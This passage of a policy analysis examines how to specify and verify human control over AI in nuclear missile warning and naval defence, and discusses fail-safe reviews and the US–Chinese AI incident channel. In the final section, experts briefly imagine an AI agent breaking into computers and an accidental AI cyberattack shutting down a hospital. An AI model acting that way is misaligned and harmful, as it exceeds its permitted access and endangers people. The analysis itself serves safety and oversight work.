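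Better surveillance can also give each side more to react to. Suppose *b* is 1, and A notices 40% of B's military movements and answers each with a move 1.5 times as large, so *a* averages 0.6. If AI raises the share to 80% and A keeps responding in the same way, *a* doubles to 1.2 and the stable pair becomes unstable. The calming effect therefore depends on whether the extra information helps A recognise harmless movements, not just notice more movements.

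Because the outcome depends on *a* times *b*, a country also gains when its opponent's warning improves. If Russian or Chinese officers could tell more reliably that no American missiles were coming, Americans would be safer too, as long as neither country used the improvement to launch sooner.

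## What a human-control requirement would have to say, and whether it can be checked

A country is safer if people on the other side check a warning properly before acting on it, so it has reason to want more than a general promise of human control. The newest promise is very general. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an officer who presses a button without reading the screen is "involved", and Bessent didn't explain which operations are major, so even an inspector with full access to both armed forces would struggle to prove a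 breach.

A requirement for human control could be as specific as existing military rules that a crew can clearly fail. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which Hayes summarises, requires a theatre warning unit to report any outage likely to exceed two minutes. Sensor coverage counts as green only if it reaches at least 75% of a threat area.

### Terms for nuclear warning

The requirement would have to cover the software that produces a warning as well as the order to launch. Amoroso and colleagues call for this, and ask that decision-makers be able to assess whether a detection is real. A testable version would list every program that can create, discard or merge a launch report, and require a log of everything each one discards. Annett and Giordano also propose auditable logs.

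Analysts could use logs to look for real missiles that the software had discarded, but this would take staff time. If the Space Force's false-track software removed 5,200 tracks a month, as an early study suggests it could, rechecking a random 5% would mean looking at 260 tracks a month. If the software discarded one real missile a month, analysts would have a 46% chance of finding at least one within a year. Such checks are therefore better at finding frequent mistakes than rare ones.

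A minimum time for assessment would stop leaders from acting on a satellite report alone. Amoroso and colleagues want systems to slow down at high-stakes decisions but don't suggest a number of minutes. A fixed number would be easy to check, but people might let the time pass without assessing the warning. A rule tied to evidence would be better, with nobody allowed to transmit a launch order until the radar crews have reported. Blair's timeline puts that report at about minute 15, five minutes before the deadline for the president's order.

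The rule would have a greater drawback against submarine-launched missiles, because it might leave no time to launch before impact. It also has to cover the loss of the radars. Allowing leaders to launch without radar evidence whenever a radar is out of action would let an ordinary breakdown remove the safeguard, but forbidding it would let an attacker force them to wait for impact by destroying the radars.

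Satellites and radars could make the same mistake if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks. Keeping one sensor channel free of learned software would prevent this. Klare and Liang would go further and, for now, avoid relying on machine learning for pattern analysis in strategic warning. Higgins asks only that the system still work if the AI fails. Engineers could test the sensor-channel requirement by switching off every learned component and checking that the channel still reports test launches. The requirement might have little downside for the United States at first, because its warning radars seem to use conventional algorithms. The downside would grow if opponents built missiles that only learned software could detect, since the channel would then fail to confirm real attacks.

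### Terms for the detector

American warning crews can already report no, medium or high confidence in a threat. A learned detector needs a similar way to report doubt, because it can give an unfamiliar object a very high score. Testers could show it objects that engineers had kept out of its training and require it to label, say, 95% of them "unsure". They would also have to limit how often it uses that label for ordinary tracks, or it could pass by labelling everything unsure. With 6,500 tracks a month, a limit of 2% would send people about four tracks a day, while 20% would send them 43. Northrop's plan to show doubtful tracks to an operator is similar. An opponent could, however, create strange-looking objects to overload the crews.

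Retesting the detector after each retraining would catch unintended changes in how it scores other tracks. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) comes close to proposing this, since she doubts that one round of testing is enough. A country's own auditors could easily check compliance by confirming that the version in service is the one that passed. According to Hayes, the United States already has boards that control changes to the warning system. These boards could presumably refuse an untested version.

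This term delays updates, because crews have to keep using the old version until the tests finish. That version may not have been trained on the new missile that prompted the retraining. The Defense Innovation Unit prefers software that retrains automatically in service, which would meet this term only if each new version were tested before crews relied on it.

### Terms for crews and interceptors

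Drills with planted false alarms would measure directly how often people catch an error. If crews caught 29 out of 29, testers could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. One crew doing one drill a month would need almost two and a half years to reach that number, so pooling results from several crews makes more sense. Drills would also expose crews to errors more often, which would make errors easier to notice. Hawley wanted Patriot crews to practise judging unclear situations, and Amoroso and colleagues want training to build "reflective skepticism".

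These drills are hard to make both realistic and safe. Under the 2011 instruction, crews start a voice report with "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required, which tells everyone listening that the attack isn't real. Leaving the words out would be a much better test of whether people doubt a false alarm. But the 1979 alarm happened because simulated attack data reached live displays, so a planted alarm should appear only on screens with no connection to other command posts, even though the drill then wouldn't test the officers the crew would normally call.

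The most useful requirement for interceptors is a limit on where, when and at what they may fire without approval. Amoroso and colleagues take the idea from a 2021 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which calls for "limits on duration, scope, and scale of use". A captain might allow automatic fire for six hours, within 20 km of the ship, at objects flying towards it below an altitude of 1 km. That ceiling would have excluded Iran Air Flight 655, which was about 4 km up when the Vincennes shot it down. It would also exclude missiles that dive from a great height, so the captain might exempt from the ceiling anything faster than 1 km per second, a speed far above any airliner's.

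These limits might not protect friendly jets coming in to land on a carrier, like those the Gettysburg mistook for cruise missiles. The captain would also need a rule for switching off automatic fire when the identification equipment fails, although this would weaken the ship's defence until someone repaired the equipment. Similarly, in missile warning, the 2011 instruction lets a theatre unit shut down the equipment that sends out reports if a fault is producing false ones.

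### A salvo at sea and a satellite report

Suppose a ship detects eight missiles flying just above the sea, 28 km away. At 300 metres a second, they take about 90 seconds to arrive. If the crew needs five seconds to approve each shot, it approves the last one after 40 seconds, when the missiles are 16 km away. At 900 metres a second, the crew has about 30 seconds and can approve six shots at most, so at least two missiles get through even if every interceptor hits.

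In the second case, a satellite reports a nuclear launch against the United States, and the president has until about minute 20 to order a launch before impact.

| Term | Ship facing a salvo | Satellite report of a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of warning as well as launch | Yes, but officers have to approve the identification rules beforehand | Yes, for every program that can create, discard or merge a report |
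| Minimum time for assessment | No, because waiting may let a missile through | Yes, until the radar crews report |
| One channel free of learned software | Only if a computer compares the channels | Yes, and officers can compare the results themselves |
| A detector that can report "unsure" | Yes, and the ship fires if the object is within its limits | Yes, and leaders wait |
| Limits on firing alone | Yes | No, because nothing may launch alone |
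| Planted false alarms | Yes, mixed with simulated real attacks so that crews don't become too hesitant | Yes |
| Testing after each retraining | Yes | Yes |

The minimum time suits only the nuclear case, while the limits on automatic fire suit only the ship. An "unsure" result is useful in both cases but should lead to opposite actions, because waiting is usually the worse mistake for the ship and launching is the worse mistake for the president. A single rule for both would be either too slow for the ship or too permissive for nuclear weapons.

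### What a fail-safe review can check

A nuclear fail-safe review is a broad, independent check on whether a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States completed its first in 1992, under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that her commission authorised more than 50 steps.

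Large parts of the 1992 report by Kirkpatrick's committee remain secret. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds strong evidence that the Pentagon carried out one major recommendation, to install coded locks for the weapons on missile submarines, and finished in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Leaders might be able to use these during the half hour of flight to undo a launch based on a false alarm, but an enemy who obtained the codes could use them to stop a real retaliation. NTI found little public information about what happened to this idea.

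Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* explains that it was to cover the weapons, NC3 and the missile-warning system, to help prevent mistakes such as a launch after a false warning. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. That page links to the redacted 1992 report but to no report from 2024, so the findings apparently aren't public. The review also finished before the Space Force accepted its new infrared processing software in September 2025, so any conclusions the reviewers reached about AI weren't based on examining that software in service.

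Williams wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. She thinks governments need to find out where they are using AI and what weaknesses it creates. She warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that human judgement remains central to decisions. She also observes that people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, and the terms above would give them specific things to test.

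NTI has held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, a list that doesn't include Russia. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, also lists a 2026 joint statement that APLN made with NTI, a European network and a Chinese research institute, the Grandview Institution. The statement shows some interest among Chinese experts but doesn't commit their government to a review.

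### Why another country can't inspect the software

Warning software is much harder to check from outside than missile silos or launchers, which inspectors can count using satellite images or site visits. An operator could replace a detector, or change a setting from human approval to automatic, without changing anything visible outside the building. Inspectors who read the code wouldn't know whether the same code was still running the next day. A government would probably also refuse to show them the code, since knowing what a detector ignores could help an attacker hide a missile.

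Cryptography could help a little. A government could publish a hash, a short string computed from the software file that would almost certainly change if the file did. The government could later use the hash to prove that the file it showed inspectors was the one it had committed to. But the hash wouldn't prove that the warning centre was running that file, so it would be more useful to the country's own auditors, who can enter the building.

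Verification matters less for terms that a country has its own reasons to follow. Retesting a detector is worthwhile even if a rival doesn't, because it reduces the chance of starting a war by mistake. Andreasen makes a similar argument for fail-safe reviews, which governments can carry out without agreements, treaties or verification.

A minimum time for assessment is harder to check, because a state that fears losing its silos may promise to wait while secretly planning to launch earlier. Even a state that intends to wait may not want to publish the number of minutes, since an attacker could try to destroy its missiles within that time. But if it keeps the number secret, the promise does little to reassure other states.

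### What governments can exchange

| What they exchange | What the other side learns | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What the government promises | Hardly at all |
| Warning procedures | How crews turn a sensor report into a warning, and who can cancel it | Partly, by watching how forces behave during alerts |
| Test standards | What a detector has to pass before crews use it | Not without access to the tests |
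| Launch notices | When and where a planned rocket will fly | Yes, mostly, because its own sensors can detect the launch |
| Incident messages | What the sender thinks went wrong | Partly, by comparing the message with its own sensor data |

Launch notices are the easiest requirement to check. They can also help prevent false alarms from harmless rockets, which a second sensor can't do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. A notice helps only if it reaches the warning crews. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but it didn't reach the Russian crews.

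Hayes wants nuclear-armed states to share their warning procedures, which he calls "a necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting their legal duty to avoid nuclear war. He points out that American adversaries don't know many of Strategic Command's terms, so the two sides lack a common vocabulary for discussing a warning. The 1992 review had already listed a lexicon of command terms as a possible step with Russia. But sharing procedures can expose weaknesses. For example, anyone who reads the released instruction can learn that a theatre site commander can drop the second release action in a crisis.

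Test standards may be easier to share because they don't have to reveal what a particular system can detect. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He was probably thinking of commercial models, but some methods, such as tests with unfamiliar inputs, could also work for warning software.

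### The US–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after their summit in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical descriptions from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither term makes clear whether a fault in a missile detector would count as an incident.

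The channel's status in late November was uncertain. Sputnik reported on 11 November that the countries were still establishing it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. On 20 November, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* described the wider dialogue as a forum for the two countries to notify each other of threats. None of these reports describes a message sent through the channel. The next round of talks was due in November, but it is unclear whether officials held it separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month.

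VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital could be another. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command and control. Company reports wouldn't cover classified warning software, so armed forces would need their own reporting rule.

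On Blair's timeline, an incident message about a missile would also have to reach the American president within about 20 minutes of launch to influence a decision to retaliate before impact. The president would then have to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker could also claim that a launch was an accident. If a state always sent such a message after an accidental launch, and an attacker sent one half the time, the message would only halve the odds that the launch was an attack. It would be more convincing if it included the missile's expected path and impact point, which American radar crews could compare with their own track.
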